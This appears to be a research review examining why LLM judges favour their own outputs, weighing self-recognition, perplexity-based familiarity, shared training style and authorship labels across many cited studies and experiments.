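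One reading of these controls weakens the hypothesis. The copy trained to pick the longer summary chose its own about equally rarely under both questions. It had probably learned to pick the longer summary whatever the prompt asked, since the prompts are similar and all require a "1" or a "2". The copy trained to pick its own summary may likewise have kept picking it when asked which one it preferred. If so, the straight line arises because training on one question changes the answers to another, and it would appear even if recognition normally had no influence on preference.

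Some evidence from the untrained models doesn't have this problem. Across pairs of summaries, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer its own summary when it was also more confident of having written it, with a correlation of 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN. But we would also expect this correlation if the model used one overall impression of a summary to answer both questions.

Panickssery and colleagues considered the reverse possibility, that models recognise their texts because the texts are better. Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those written by the fine-tuned models (which scored 0.46), so the training had not improved the summaries. A model might still identify a summary as its own because it rates the summary highly.

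They also named the source of each summary in the prompt, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the two names swapped. On XSUM, swapping the names lowered GPT-4's preference for its own summary from 0.73 to 0.32, and GPT-3.5's from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN the changes were small (0.94 to 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.46 to 0.40 for GPT-3.5), and Llama 2 hardly responded to the names on either dataset. Naming the author can evidently change a verdict, at least for some models and texts, but a model that responds to names may not identify the author itself when no name is given.

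The researchers acknowledge that their experiments cannot fully validate the causal claim, and they separate two versions of it. Their evidence concerns whether models that are better at recognising their own text show more self-preference. It is less informative about whether a model prefers a particular summary because it has recognised that summary, which is how most readers would understand the claim. The amount of undeserved preference to explain is also uncertain, since Roytburg and colleagues' re-test found none by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 on these summaries.

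### How well newer models do

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) concluded that models mostly cannot recognise their own text. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read every text and was asked whether it had written it. The models were right 82% of the time on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. A model that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time, because each model had written only a tenth of the texts.

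That comparison is a harsh test, because a model can fail it and still have some ability to recognise its own text. Suppose a model labels as its own 60 of the 100 texts it wrote and 270 of the 900 it didn't. It is twice as likely to label a text as its own if it wrote it, but it is right in only 690 of 1,000 cases, or 69%, compared with 90% for always answering "no". Its F1, a score that reflects both missed texts and false claims, would be 28%. All ten real models scored below 30%.

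In the other test, the models chose the author from a list of all ten names and were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as by guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The names were part of the problem. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that "gpt-5" had not been released and so could not be a real option. A model might know its own style well and still fail this test because its training data ended before its name was public.

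In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, with 21 models from seven companies. The texts were responses to 250 prompts for summaries, conversation, code and replies to safety-related questions. A model's own texts and other texts counted equally, so guessing would score 50%. When the models saw two texts and had to pick their own, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right at least about 80% of the time on all four kinds of text. When they saw one text at a time, most models scored much closer to 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to eighth.

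How the texts are presented thus explains much of the disagreement. Bai and colleagues showed models one text at a time, while Panickssery and colleagues got their best results with pairs, where a model can compare the wording of the two. If recognition drives self-preference, judges should favour their own text more in pairs than when scoring single texts. Pombal and colleagues found this difference on IFEval. However, any small preference is easier to see when a judge has to choose, so their result fits the other explanations just as well.

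### Taking good text for one's own

A model can do well at recognition without knowing its own style if it usually writes the better text and claims the better text as its own. According to St. Amand and colleagues, *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models mostly do this. The models Bai and colleagues tested seem to have reasoned in a similar way, since their written reasoning often linked high-quality text with the GPT and Claude families. GLM-4.5, which said it was Claude in half of the trials when asked who it was, often claimed well-written texts as its own.

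St. Amand and colleagues tested the idea using the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. When models had to pick their own text from a pair, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the judge's rating exceeded the other writer's. Models were right nearly every time against much weaker writers but less than half the time against stronger ones, whose text they tended to claim as their own. The researchers also asked many of the models which text was better, using almost the same prompt. Differences between models in this preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the differences in recognition, depending on the kind of text.

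Models' tendency to claim the better text doesn't fully explain how often they recognise their own. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurate each model would be if the other writer had the same rating. The average was 60% for pairs and 54% for single texts. The estimate for pairs was clearly above chance in 17 of 23 model settings (some models were tested both with and without written reasoning). Some of these estimates are shaky. The 64% for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is an extrapolation, because no other rated model in the study came within 80 points of its rating.

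A judge model may also prefer one of two equally rated texts, because the ratings average over many people and many requests, and the model's preferences may differ from that average. If it prefers its own texts for some reason other than recognition, such as their predictability, and labels whichever text it prefers as its own, it will identify its texts more often than chance even against an equally rated writer. The preference would then cause the apparent recognition.

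Recognition and preference may also be closely correlated without either influencing the other, if the same training produces both. For example, a developer might train a model to write clear, friendly answers and to rate such answers highly. The model would then pick the clear, friendly answer both when asked which of two answers is its own and when asked which is better.

### A direction for "self-written" text

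One way to separate these possibilities is to change the model's activations while it runs. Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a direction in the activations of the Llama 3 chat model that marks a text as the model's own. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer of the network, that researchers can add to or remove from the activations. To find it, they took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, where the model had attributed both correctly, and subtracted the average activations for the human texts from the average for the model's own.

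Adding this direction in the middle layers, at the right strength, made the model claim to have written every text it read, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any of them. Without intervention, the model attributed a newspaper passage about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with the direction added, it said it had written the passage itself. Adding the direction didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to an unrelated question about names, so the effect wasn't just a general tendency to agree.

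Forcing an answer doesn't prove that the model normally produces its answers that way, so the researchers also removed the direction. The share of texts the model claimed as its own fell from about 50% to under 30%. In another test, they added the direction only to the words of the text being assessed, not to the model's answer. This made the model more likely to claim the text, and when the model was shown two texts, the change could affect which one it picked as its own.

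It is less clear what the direction represents. The texts that matched it most closely were cheerful and conversational, and those that matched it least were unpleasant or very technical. These are roughly the kinds of text that developers train a chat model to produce and to avoid, so the direction may represent text that sounds like a good chat assistant as much as text by this particular model. The rest of the study supports this interpretation. When all the texts had the same length, the chat model could still tell its own writing from human writing, but could barely tell it from other chat models' writing, if at all. Being able to tell its own writing from a human's would be of little help to a model acting as a judge, because judges usually compare their own text with text by other models.

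In one of the study's collections, the model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, so a model that relied on perplexity would almost always have recognised its own text. Yet the model's judgments of authorship were only weakly related to perplexity, with correlations of 0.16 or less. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), however, found that perplexity didn't consistently distinguish a Llama model's own news summaries from human ones when the prompt that had produced them was missing.

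In this model, recognition seems to be more than a response to predictable text. But Ackerman and Panickssery measured claims of authorship, not ratings of quality. An experiment could test whether recognition affects ratings by adding the direction to the model's activations for one of two equally good texts and asking the model which is better.

### Training a judge to claim another model's text

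St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to recognise their own text, then measured their preference for it by having each model rank its own answers among those of other models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. Training on pairs of texts from ordinary conversations moved GPT-OSS 20B's own answers up by an average of 0.76 of a rank, and those of Qwen 3.0 30B up by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after training in five of seven conditions. Ranking a list is a different task from picking "1" or "2", so a habit of answering in a certain way explains these results less easily than it explains the linear relationship that Panickssery and colleagues found between recognition and preference.

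They then trained GPT-OSS 20B to label Qwen's text as its own. If preference follows what a judge labels as its own, this training should make the judge favour Qwen's answers, and it ranked them 1.14 places higher than before. After Qwen was trained to label GPT-OSS 120B's text as its own, it ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

St. Amand and colleagues interpret this as evidence that preference follows authorship and not merely a sharper sense of style. They may be right, but the training taught the judge both to pick out Qwen's text and to call that text its own. The judge may rank Qwen's text higher only because it has picked that text hundreds of times. The study lacks a control judge trained to pick out Qwen's text under a neutral description, such as "the text by author X". If that judge came to favour Qwen's text just as much, calling the text its own would not explain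 the preference.

Even with that control, such experiments could show only that recognition can produce a preference after special training. To test whether it does so in judges without that training, it is better to change the text than the judge.

### Two synonyms and a paraphrase

Panickssery and colleagues had suggested rewording texts so that models would no longer recognise them. Mahbub and Feng (2026) followed this up in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave its reasons, and judges then compared pairs of answers, exactly one of which was correct. The researchers dropped verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. When a judge's own answer was wrong, the judge was more likely to favour that answer if it identified the answer as its own, with a correlation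 of 0.63.

Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. After this change, judges recognised their answers less often and showed less undeserved self-preference. The new words might have made the answers worse, so Mahbub and Feng showed 500 answers before and after the change to 30 people, who saw no difference in quality. The changes also had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer in a pair.

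For four further judges, Mahbub and Feng give exact figures:

| Judge | Backs its own wrong answer: before, after | Recognises its own answer (overall): before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2%, 66.5% | 8.3%, 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2%, 67.8% | 67.0%, 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7%, 68.6% | 76.2%, 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4%, 36.1% | 46.2%, 42.8% |

These figures fit the recognition account less well than the correlation does. Mistral-Small picked out its own answer only 8% of the time, yet it preferred its own wrong answers about as often as GPT-OSS 20B, which recognised its answers 76% of the time. The synonyms reduced undeserved preference most in Mistral-Small, by almost 7 points, while its recognition fell by about 1 point. Some of its recognition failures may be cases where its answer changed with the order of the texts. Even so, the synonyms can't have reduced its preference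 mainly by stopping it from identifying its answers as its own.

The synonym experiment doesn't show whether a judge recognises its own text or simply prefers familiar text, because replacing a word the model chose with a synonym also makes the text less predictable to that model. A judge that simply prefers predictable text would respond in the same way as one that recognises its own writing, and would respond more to changes in its own answer than to changes in other models' answers. Mahbub and Feng took the idea of making small changes from methods for detecting machine-written text, which measure how much such changes affect a text's perplexity.

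Next they had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-preference and recognition both rose, although self-preference should have fallen further if it depended on style. Mahbub and Feng argue that when the styles match, the judge relies on content, so it prefers the answer it agrees with and also identifies that answer as its own. The same problem arose with the MMLU questions.

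This result is also hard to explain with a simple familiarity account, because the paraphrase should have made the competitor's answer more predictable to the judge and so more likely to be preferred. Defenders of the account could reply that predictability depends on content as well as wording. If a model would itself answer C, an argument for C will be more predictable to it than an argument for B, even when it has worded both.

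To test whether judges favour their own style or their own beliefs, Mahbub and Feng swapped the arguments for the two options. Each judge saw the wrong option it had chosen with an argument by its competitor, and the correct option with an argument by the judge itself. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct option, which the researchers take as a sign that these judges favour their own writing even against their earlier choice. The two weaker judges became more likely to stay with their wrong option. But strong models probably also write better arguments, so the same pattern would appear if every judge leaned towards the more convincing argument. Strong judges would then tend to follow their own arguments, and weak judges their competitor's.

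### Words inserted into a model's reply

In all of these tests, the model reads the text afresh, so the text is its only evidence. Within a single session, as a model writes, it can also draw on the activations it computed for each earlier word. These might indicate whether the model was about to produce a given word in its reply.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic with the company's Claude models. He inserted a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", into the model's reply as though the model had written it, and then asked about it. Claude Opus 4.1 said that the word had been an accident, but it could have concluded this just from reading the conversation, where "bread" was clearly out of place. So Lindsey repeated the test and added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations from before the inserted word.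 The text was the same, but the model now accepted the word as intended. Its answer must therefore have depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text.

Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most clearly, and some other models showed it to a lesser degree. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable and that the mechanism behind them may be quite narrow.

In other tests of inserted text, a model could more easily answer by judging style. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tells Llama 3.1 70B in the prompt that researchers may have written the beginning of its reply, and suggests looking for abrupt changes of style and phrases it would not naturally choose. A model can follow that advice by rereading the reply, just as it would with a text from another session. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks eight models a plainer question, whether they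 really wrote every word of their earlier turns, but a model could also answer that by judging style.

The route Lindsey found could matter when a model revises or grades an answer it has just given in the same conversation. It can't explain self-preference in the usual blind evaluation, where the judge reads both texts in a new session.

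## Whether models simply prefer text they find predictable

Wataoka and colleagues proposed the familiarity account, which explains self-preference without requiring a model to recognize its own text. It assumes that a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, and that judges overrate low-perplexity text whoever wrote it. If both are true, a judge will tend to overrate its own text and will treat equally predictable text from another source the same way.

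A judge may find its own answers more predictable and also favor predictable answers, yet these two effects may explain very little of its bias toward itself. For example, if the judge's own answers average 0.3 lower in log perplexity than its rivals' answers, and each drop of 1 raises an answer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points more than its quality warrants, predictability would give the judge's answers a 3-point advantage. If the judge's measured bias is 20 points, the other 17 would have some other cause.

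A general liking for stock phrases, which nearly every model finds predictable, would raise a text's score with all judges alike, so it couldn't explain why a model rates its own text higher than other judges do. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that on one set of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, without being told who had written it. The familiarity account can explain this only if the answer is more predictable to its author than to the outside judges.

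### Votes sorted by perplexity

The first premise is well supported. Wataoka and colleagues' measurements agreed with it, and Pombal and colleagues found much the same with nine newer open models. Each model's own texts were rarely among those that were more surprising to it.

To test the second premise, Wataoka and colleagues went back to the pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They computed each answer's perplexity, which measures how surprising it was to the judge given the user's question, and grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose a given answer. People may prefer predictable answers too, since a garbled answer is both surprising and bad. A judge therefore shows bias if its choices depend on perplexity more strongly than people's do.

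This was true of four of the six models they tested (two sizes of Vicuna, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b). The researchers then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that didn't. For these four models, an answer with a given advantage in perplexity won about as often whether or not the judge had written it. So once we know how predictable the two answers are, learning that the judge wrote one of them tells us little more about the verdict. This is the most direct evidence for the account.

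The main gap in the perplexity analysis is GPT-4, which had by far the highest bias score of the study's eight judges. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they left both out. Of the remaining six, only Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b had shown a clear preference for their own text. The researchers added several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also responded to perplexity more than people did. But the dataset had no answers by these added models, so the researchers couldn't compare how they judged their own text with how they judged other models' text.

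One of the four models also doesn't fit the predictability explanation. Oasst-pythia-12b favoured predictable answers more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than others' were, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. Perhaps its own answers were only a little more predictable, or something else about them made it favour them less.

The analysis is also correlational. An answer may be predictable because it is clear or keeps to the question, and judges may prefer it for those qualities. Length may matter too, because later words are easier to predict with more context, and many judges like long answers. Comparing judges with voters removes the effect of such qualities only if both groups value them equally.

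### Predictable text by other writers

If judges overrate predictable text regardless of who wrote it, they should also do so when none of the text is their own. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara tested this with GPT-4 as the judge in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), which partly fills the gap in the Chatbot Arena analysis. They used SummEval, a 2021 dataset in which 16 systems, all older than GPT-4, summarized 100 news articles. Experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence.

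Summaries that GPT-4 gave a 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, compared with 5.34 for those it gave a 5. For the experts' ratings, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36. GPT-4's ratings therefore followed predictability much more closely. But the perplexities came from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, so they measure how predictable the summaries were to that model rather than to GPT-4 itself. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because GPT-4 and the experts may have used each rating at different rates. If GPT-4 gave fewer 5s than the experts, its top group would be more select and could have lower perplexity even if both ranked the summaries the same way.

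GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of more predictable articles. The articles had an average perplexity of 8.32 when GPT-4 rated the summary 2 for coherence, and 6.51 when it rated the summary 5. The experts' ratings showed no such trend. A preference for predictable summaries could produce this result if predictable articles lead to predictable summaries. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have interpreted the less predictable articles less accurately and rated their summaries lower as a result. Wataoka and colleagues similarly suggest that surprising text often comes from fields in which the judge model has limited competence.

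Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, compared the judge with people text by text, which avoids the problem of unequal groups. They put the two sets of scores on a common scale and calculated

excess = judge's score − human score

bias = rank correlation between the excess and log P(text | input)

The likelihood, P(text | input), is the probability the model gives to the whole text. The bias is 0 if the judge scores probable texts no more generously than improbable ones, and 1 if its scores always become more generous as the texts become more probable. Llama 2 13B had a bias of 0.17 when judging sentences that systems had generated from structured data, and 0.21 when judging systems' grammar corrections. GPT-3.5 had biases of 0.38 and 0.43 on the same tasks.

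Text length could also explain these numbers, because longer texts are less probable and a judge that was harsher than people on long texts would show the same correlation. OpenAI didn't release GPT-3.5's probabilities, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's instead. Their result therefore shows that GPT-3.5 overrated text that was predictable to a different company's model. That supports the second premise, but it looks like a preference for text that is predictable to models in general, which doesn't by itself lead a judge to favour its own text.

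In the data task, both judges were more biased when rating relevance (0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.28 for Llama 2) than when rating fluency (0.26 and 0.20), as Ohi and colleagues had expected. Fluent text is usually more probable, so a judge that gives probable text a high mark for fluency may well be right. But relevance depends on the data a sentence describes, and a fluent sentence can get the data wrong.

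Examples in the prompt can reduce the bias, so it is not a fixed consequence of predicting the next word. Ohi and colleagues put eight badly misjudged texts into the prompt with their human scores. On the data task, Llama 2's bias then fell from 0.17 to 0.02, a marginally significant change, though GPT-3.5's fell only to 0.32.

### What perplexity leaves unexplained

If predictability fully explained self-preference, a judge should treat its own text and other text alike when it finds both equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues tested this with their nine open judges, using the ratio of false passes described earlier, where 1 means equal leniency. They sorted the texts each judge had assessed into quarters by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. Only the most predictable quarter held enough of the judges' own texts to give a reliable result. In a separate test, they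 asked each judge whether it had written each text, and split its own texts by the answer.

| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter | Own texts the judge claims | Own texts the judge disowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

In the most predictable quarter of texts on LiveCodeBench, the judges were about 1.5 times as likely to pass their own failing programs as others' (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). This is evidence that predictability alone doesn't explain the bias. Hardly any bias remained on HealthBench, and none on IFEval. The IFEval result slightly favours predictability as an explanation, because the ratio was above 1 both for texts the judges claimed and for texts they disowned, so a small overall bias seems to disappear when predictability is similar.

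However, a quarter of all the texts covers a wide range of predictability. Within that range, the judges' own programs may have been more predictable on average than other models' programs, so some of the 1.48 could still come from predictability. The test also requires access to the judge's probabilities, so it leaves out GPT-5, the judge with the largest bias on this benchmark.

Length mattered more than perplexity. Across the twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Pombal and colleagues point out that long outputs are harder to assess. A judge that can't find the fault in a long program may instead assess whether the approach looks right, and its own approach usually will look right to it.

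Judges were lenient on the programs they claimed as their own and harsh on the ones they said were not theirs. This split may be weaker support for the rival account than it looks, since here too a judge may claim a text because it rates it highly. If it judges a program correct, it may both pass it and claim it, even if its belief about authorship has no effect on its verdict.

The split between claimed and disowned programs may also reflect differences between judges. GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of about 6 on this benchmark, while several other open judges were near 1. If GPT-oss-120B claimed most of its programs and the less biased judges disowned most of theirs, the ratio would be higher for claimed programs even if no judge treated its claimed and disowned programs differently. The claimed programs may also be more predictable. Sorting the texts by both perplexity and recognition would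 help with this last problem if enough of each judge's own texts fell into each group.

In *Fairness or Fluency*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed judge models two answers to a multiple-choice question, one right and one wrong, sometimes in two languages. Most of the judges favored English answers, although the prompt instructed them to ignore language. Training data contains far more English than Yoruba or Swahili, so this could just be a preference for predictable, low-perplexity text.

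An answer may have high perplexity for a model only because the model would have phrased it differently. Zhou and colleagues therefore had each judge answer the question, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the right and wrong answers in the judge's phrasing. They computed perplexity only over the words that gave the answer. In one moral philosophy question, for example, the right answer was that an action is permissible "apart from its effects" and the wrong one was that it is permissible "only because of its effects".

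They compared two ways of predicting a judge's choice. One used only the difference in log-perplexity between the answers, and the other added a term for the language:

preference = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in log-perplexity) + γ(language)

The language term improved the predictions, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, so the bias towards English is not only a preference for predictable text. In the plotted data for one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the judge's preferences that perplexity accounted for, roughly 9% to 16%.

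That may be too low. Zhou and colleagues could not check all of GPT-4.1's rewrites by hand, and errors in the perplexities would make perplexity look less influential and language more so. The judge also did not write the answers, so the study does not test self-preference directly. It does suggest that a judge can favour a recognisable kind of text for reasons that perplexity doesn't measure, and a model's own style might be another such kind.

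### Changing the wording and keeping the content

All of these studies observe texts that happen to differ in perplexity. It would be better to vary how predictable a single text is without changing its meaning, and see whether its score changes. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Perplexity Trap* with retrievers, the models that search engines use to score a document's relevance to a query. These retrievers are built on language models such as BERT, but they return only a score, so they have no text of their own to prefer.

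The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite human documents at several temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely words more often, so the rewrites differed in perplexity, but human readers confirmed that they kept nearly the same meaning. On all three collections of documents, the retriever ANCE gave higher scores to the more predictable versions, and the correlations between perplexity and score were stronger than −0.8. These correlations use averages for each temperature, so they don't show how much individual documents vary.

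Even small changes of meaning could distort this result, so Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect in another way. They predicted each document's perplexity solely from whether a person or a model had written it, and then related the retriever's score to that prediction. With only two kinds of writer, this comes down to a simple division:

effect = (average score of model text − average score of human text) / (average perplexity of model text − average perplexity of human text)

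If the model's versions score 0.2 higher and have a perplexity 10 points lower, the estimated effect is −0.02 per point. Across six retrievers and three collections, the effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of the 18 combinations. On a collection of scientific papers, it was significant for only one retriever. Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak, although a small difference in score can change a ranking.

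The division attributes the entire difference in score between model text and human text to perplexity. The formula would give the same number if the retrievers scored the model's versions higher for their tidier grammar. It assumes that a model's rewriting affects the score only through perplexity, and whether that is true is much of what we want to know. The rewrites at different temperatures are better evidence, because a model wrote all of them.

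The closest experiment on judges is Mahbub and Feng's synonym replacement, which changed predictability and recognition together. To separate the two, researchers could also change words in other models' answers until they were equally surprising to the judge. If the judge lowered their scores just as much, recognition would explain little beyond what predictability already explains.

### Why training might link predictability to quality

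If judges do prefer probable text, they must have learned to. In the first stage of training, developers adjust a model to assign as high a probability as possible to a huge collection of text. Much of that text is competent prose, so the model tends to assign mistakes and muddled sentences a low probability. A model that has learned to treat improbable wording as a sign of poor work would often be right, but it would underrate good work that was unusual.

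Wang and colleagues showed, in a simplified model of a retriever, that the weight changes that reduce errors in predicting missing words partly coincide with those that reduce errors in scoring relevance. A retriever that learns to score relevance therefore also becomes somewhat sensitive to perplexity. This would explain why the better retrievers in earlier work had a stronger bias towards machine-written text. The proof doesn't cover chat models that judge by writing a verdict, though something similar may happen in them.

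Later in training, developers usually tune a model on human ratings so that it produces the kind of answer people prefer. In the idealised case that Rafailov and colleagues describe in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the effect on any answer is

log p(after tuning) − log p(before tuning) = r / β + c

Here r is the answer's reward, which stands for how highly people would rate it. The number β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour, and c is the same for all answers to a given question. If two answers were equally probable before tuning, the one people would rate higher is more probable afterwards. Low perplexity then partly reflects how highly people would rate an answer, but an answer may also be probable just because its wording is common.

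This suggests another explanation, in which predictability is a side effect. The same tuning may teach a model both to write with certain features, such as stated assumptions, and to rate them highly. Those features would make its own text predictable to it, but as a judge it would respond to the features, not the predictability. Wataoka and colleagues come close to this view in discussing GPT-4. They found that its disputed verdicts often depended on style rather than clear factual errors, as with the list of blue items, and they suggest that it rewards answers that follow its own policies.

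This shared-style explanation fits several other findings. According to Pombal and colleagues, *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that judges can favour models trained on text the judges had generated. Such models have learned to write like the judge. Awuni and colleagues cite another 2025 study in which judges favoured models that behave similarly to them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) applies this idea to try to reduce self-preference through response style and the data used late in training. These findings fit the familiarity account equally well, since a judge presumably finds text by similar models predictable.

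Removing style altogether may help separate a preference for predictable text from a preference for shared style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports an experiment in which judges rated selections made by themselves or other models, with no characteristic prose to respond to. The judges seemed to favour their own selections, but the preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. The paper treats this as evidence against familiarity, because each model has its own pattern of choosing and should find its own selections the most familiar. But a selection may not be predictable to a model in the way a sentence is. The result fits more easily with the shared-style explanation, since the selections had no prose style, and with recognition, since a judge has little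 by which to recognise its own selections.

### When the rival's text is more predictable

The accounts are hard to tell apart because a judge's own text is usually also the more predictable one, but their predictions can differ when it isn't. Suppose a user asks why leaves change colour, and a model answers with an odd comparison to a shop clearing its shelves. Its rival gives the standard textbook explanation. People rate the two answers equally. The model later judges the pair without being told who wrote what. For that model, its own answer has a perplexity of 7 and the rival's has a perplexity of 4.

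On the familiarity account, the judge should prefer its rival's textbook answer because it is more predictable. If recognition drives the preference and the judge correctly identifies its own answer, it should prefer its own. But a judge that identifies its text by how predictable it is would mistake the textbook answer for its own and choose it, which is also what the familiarity account predicts. On the shared-style explanation, the choice depends on what training rewarded. If training rewarded lively comparisons, the judge may prefer its own answer even though the exact words are surprising. Attributed authorship predicts no preference, because the judge has seen no label showing who wrote each answer.

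Wataoka and colleagues' sorted pairs include cases like this, in which the judge found its own answer less predictable than the other. The four models that fit the pattern didn't noticeably favour such answers for being their own. This supports familiarity over recognition as the explanation for those models' preferences, but they were small models from 2023 and may have had little ability to recognise their own text.

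A better test would use a judge that often recognises its own text and whose probabilities are public. GPT-OSS 20B, which picked out its own answers 76% of the time in Mahbub and Feng's study, meets both conditions. Researchers could collect pairs of equally good answers in which its own is less predictable to it, ask it in a separate session which one it wrote, and examine its preferences in the pairs where it correctly identified its own. If it prefers the other answer, predictability affects its choice more than authorship does. If it prefers its own, the familiarity account can't be the whole explanation for that judge.

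## What happens when a model is told that a text or a name is its own

In a blind evaluation, the judge sees only the text, but many real prompts also identify a text as the model's own or give the model's name. A program that asks a model to improve a draft may present the draft as the model's own. A chatbot's earlier answers are marked as its turns in the conversation. The hidden instructions at the start of a chat on a company's website often name the model. Any of these cues could change the model's verdict on the same text.

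The effect of an authorship label is easier to isolate than that of recognition or familiarity. Researchers give a judge the same text under two labels and subtract one score from the other:

label effect = score when labelled "yours" − score when labelled "another's"

The text is the same both times, so its quality, style and length can't explain a difference. It is less obvious what the judge responds to in the label. If Claude reads that Claude wrote a post, it could be responding to the post being its own, to whatever its training data contained about how well Claude writes, or to both.

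### Labels with real names

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, labelled posts with the names of real models. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. The models then chose the best post for each title, first with no names shown, then with the right names, and then with two sets of wrong names.

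Without names on the posts, each judge chose its own about half the time, compared with a third expected by chance. With the correct names, the rate at which Claude chose its own posts rose from 46.7% to 60%, but ChatGPT's rate fell from 50% to 44.7% and Gemini's fell from 45.3% to 11.3%. When the researchers put Claude's name on Gemini's posts, Gemini chose those posts 51.4% of the time.

The examples Saraf and colleagues give don't fit their claim that, under one set of wrong names, the judges favoured posts they took to be their own. Gemini preferred posts under Claude's name, and Claude preferred posts under ChatGPT's name, so both judges favoured posts that carried a rival's name.

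Reputation explains the results better than self-preference does. All three judges tended to rate posts higher when they were labelled Claude and lower when they were labelled Gemini, regardless of who had written them. When the labels were correct, Claude's support for its own posts rose by 13 points, but ChatGPT's support for Claude's posts also rose by 11, so self-preference can explain little of Claude's increase. In the 2024 experiment in which Panickssery and colleagues swapped the names on news summaries, GPT-4 may also have responded to the named models' reputations.

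### "Your own selection"

The obvious remedy is to leave out the names. A team at the South Korean university KAIST did this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the study in which judges rated selections instead of prose. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received 200 prewritten one-sentence story ingredients, such as events, characters and settings. Each model picked 20 as the most useful for a single story and repeated the task until it had made 30 selections, giving 300 sets in total.

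The ten models then scored every set from 1 to 7 on four scales: originality, coherence, how much the ingredients depend on one another ("dimensionality"), and whether the story would be worth telling ("tellability"). In the blind round, seven of the ten gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points and GPT-5.5 by 0.86. Grok 4.3 scored its own sets 0.67 points lower. But nearly every judge liked Kimi's sets, so the raw difference can't be read as bias. The researchers therefore estimated

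score = β₀ + β × own + judge + chooser + set

Here "own" is 1 if the judge made the set and 0 otherwise. The last three terms adjust for harsh judges, for models that choose well and for the merits of a particular set. The self-preference that remains is β, which was 0.181 points with all ten judges and 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

The researchers had good reason to leave those two out, since at least 81% of their ratings on every scale fell on two neighbouring scores. Llama, for example, gave its own sets an average of 5.51 and all other sets 5.47. If the other judges rated Llama's sets below average, the formula would count Llama as overrating its own.

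The average was 0.003, but when the researchers allowed β to vary between the ten judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 points, so some judges may have overrated their own sets while others underrated theirs.

For the labelled round, the researchers paired each judge's own sets with sets by other models that the judge had given almost the same scores in blind scoring. Within a pair, the average scores had to be within 0.25 points of each other and the scores on each scale within one point. Each judge had 40 pairs and saw one set at a time. The prompt called the set either "your own selection" or the selection of "another language model", and half the labels were false.

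Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average. The gap was largest for dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53) and smaller for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29). True authorship made almost no difference. Under the self-label, judges gave an average of 4.92 to sets they had made and 4.91 to sets they hadn't. Under the other label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48.

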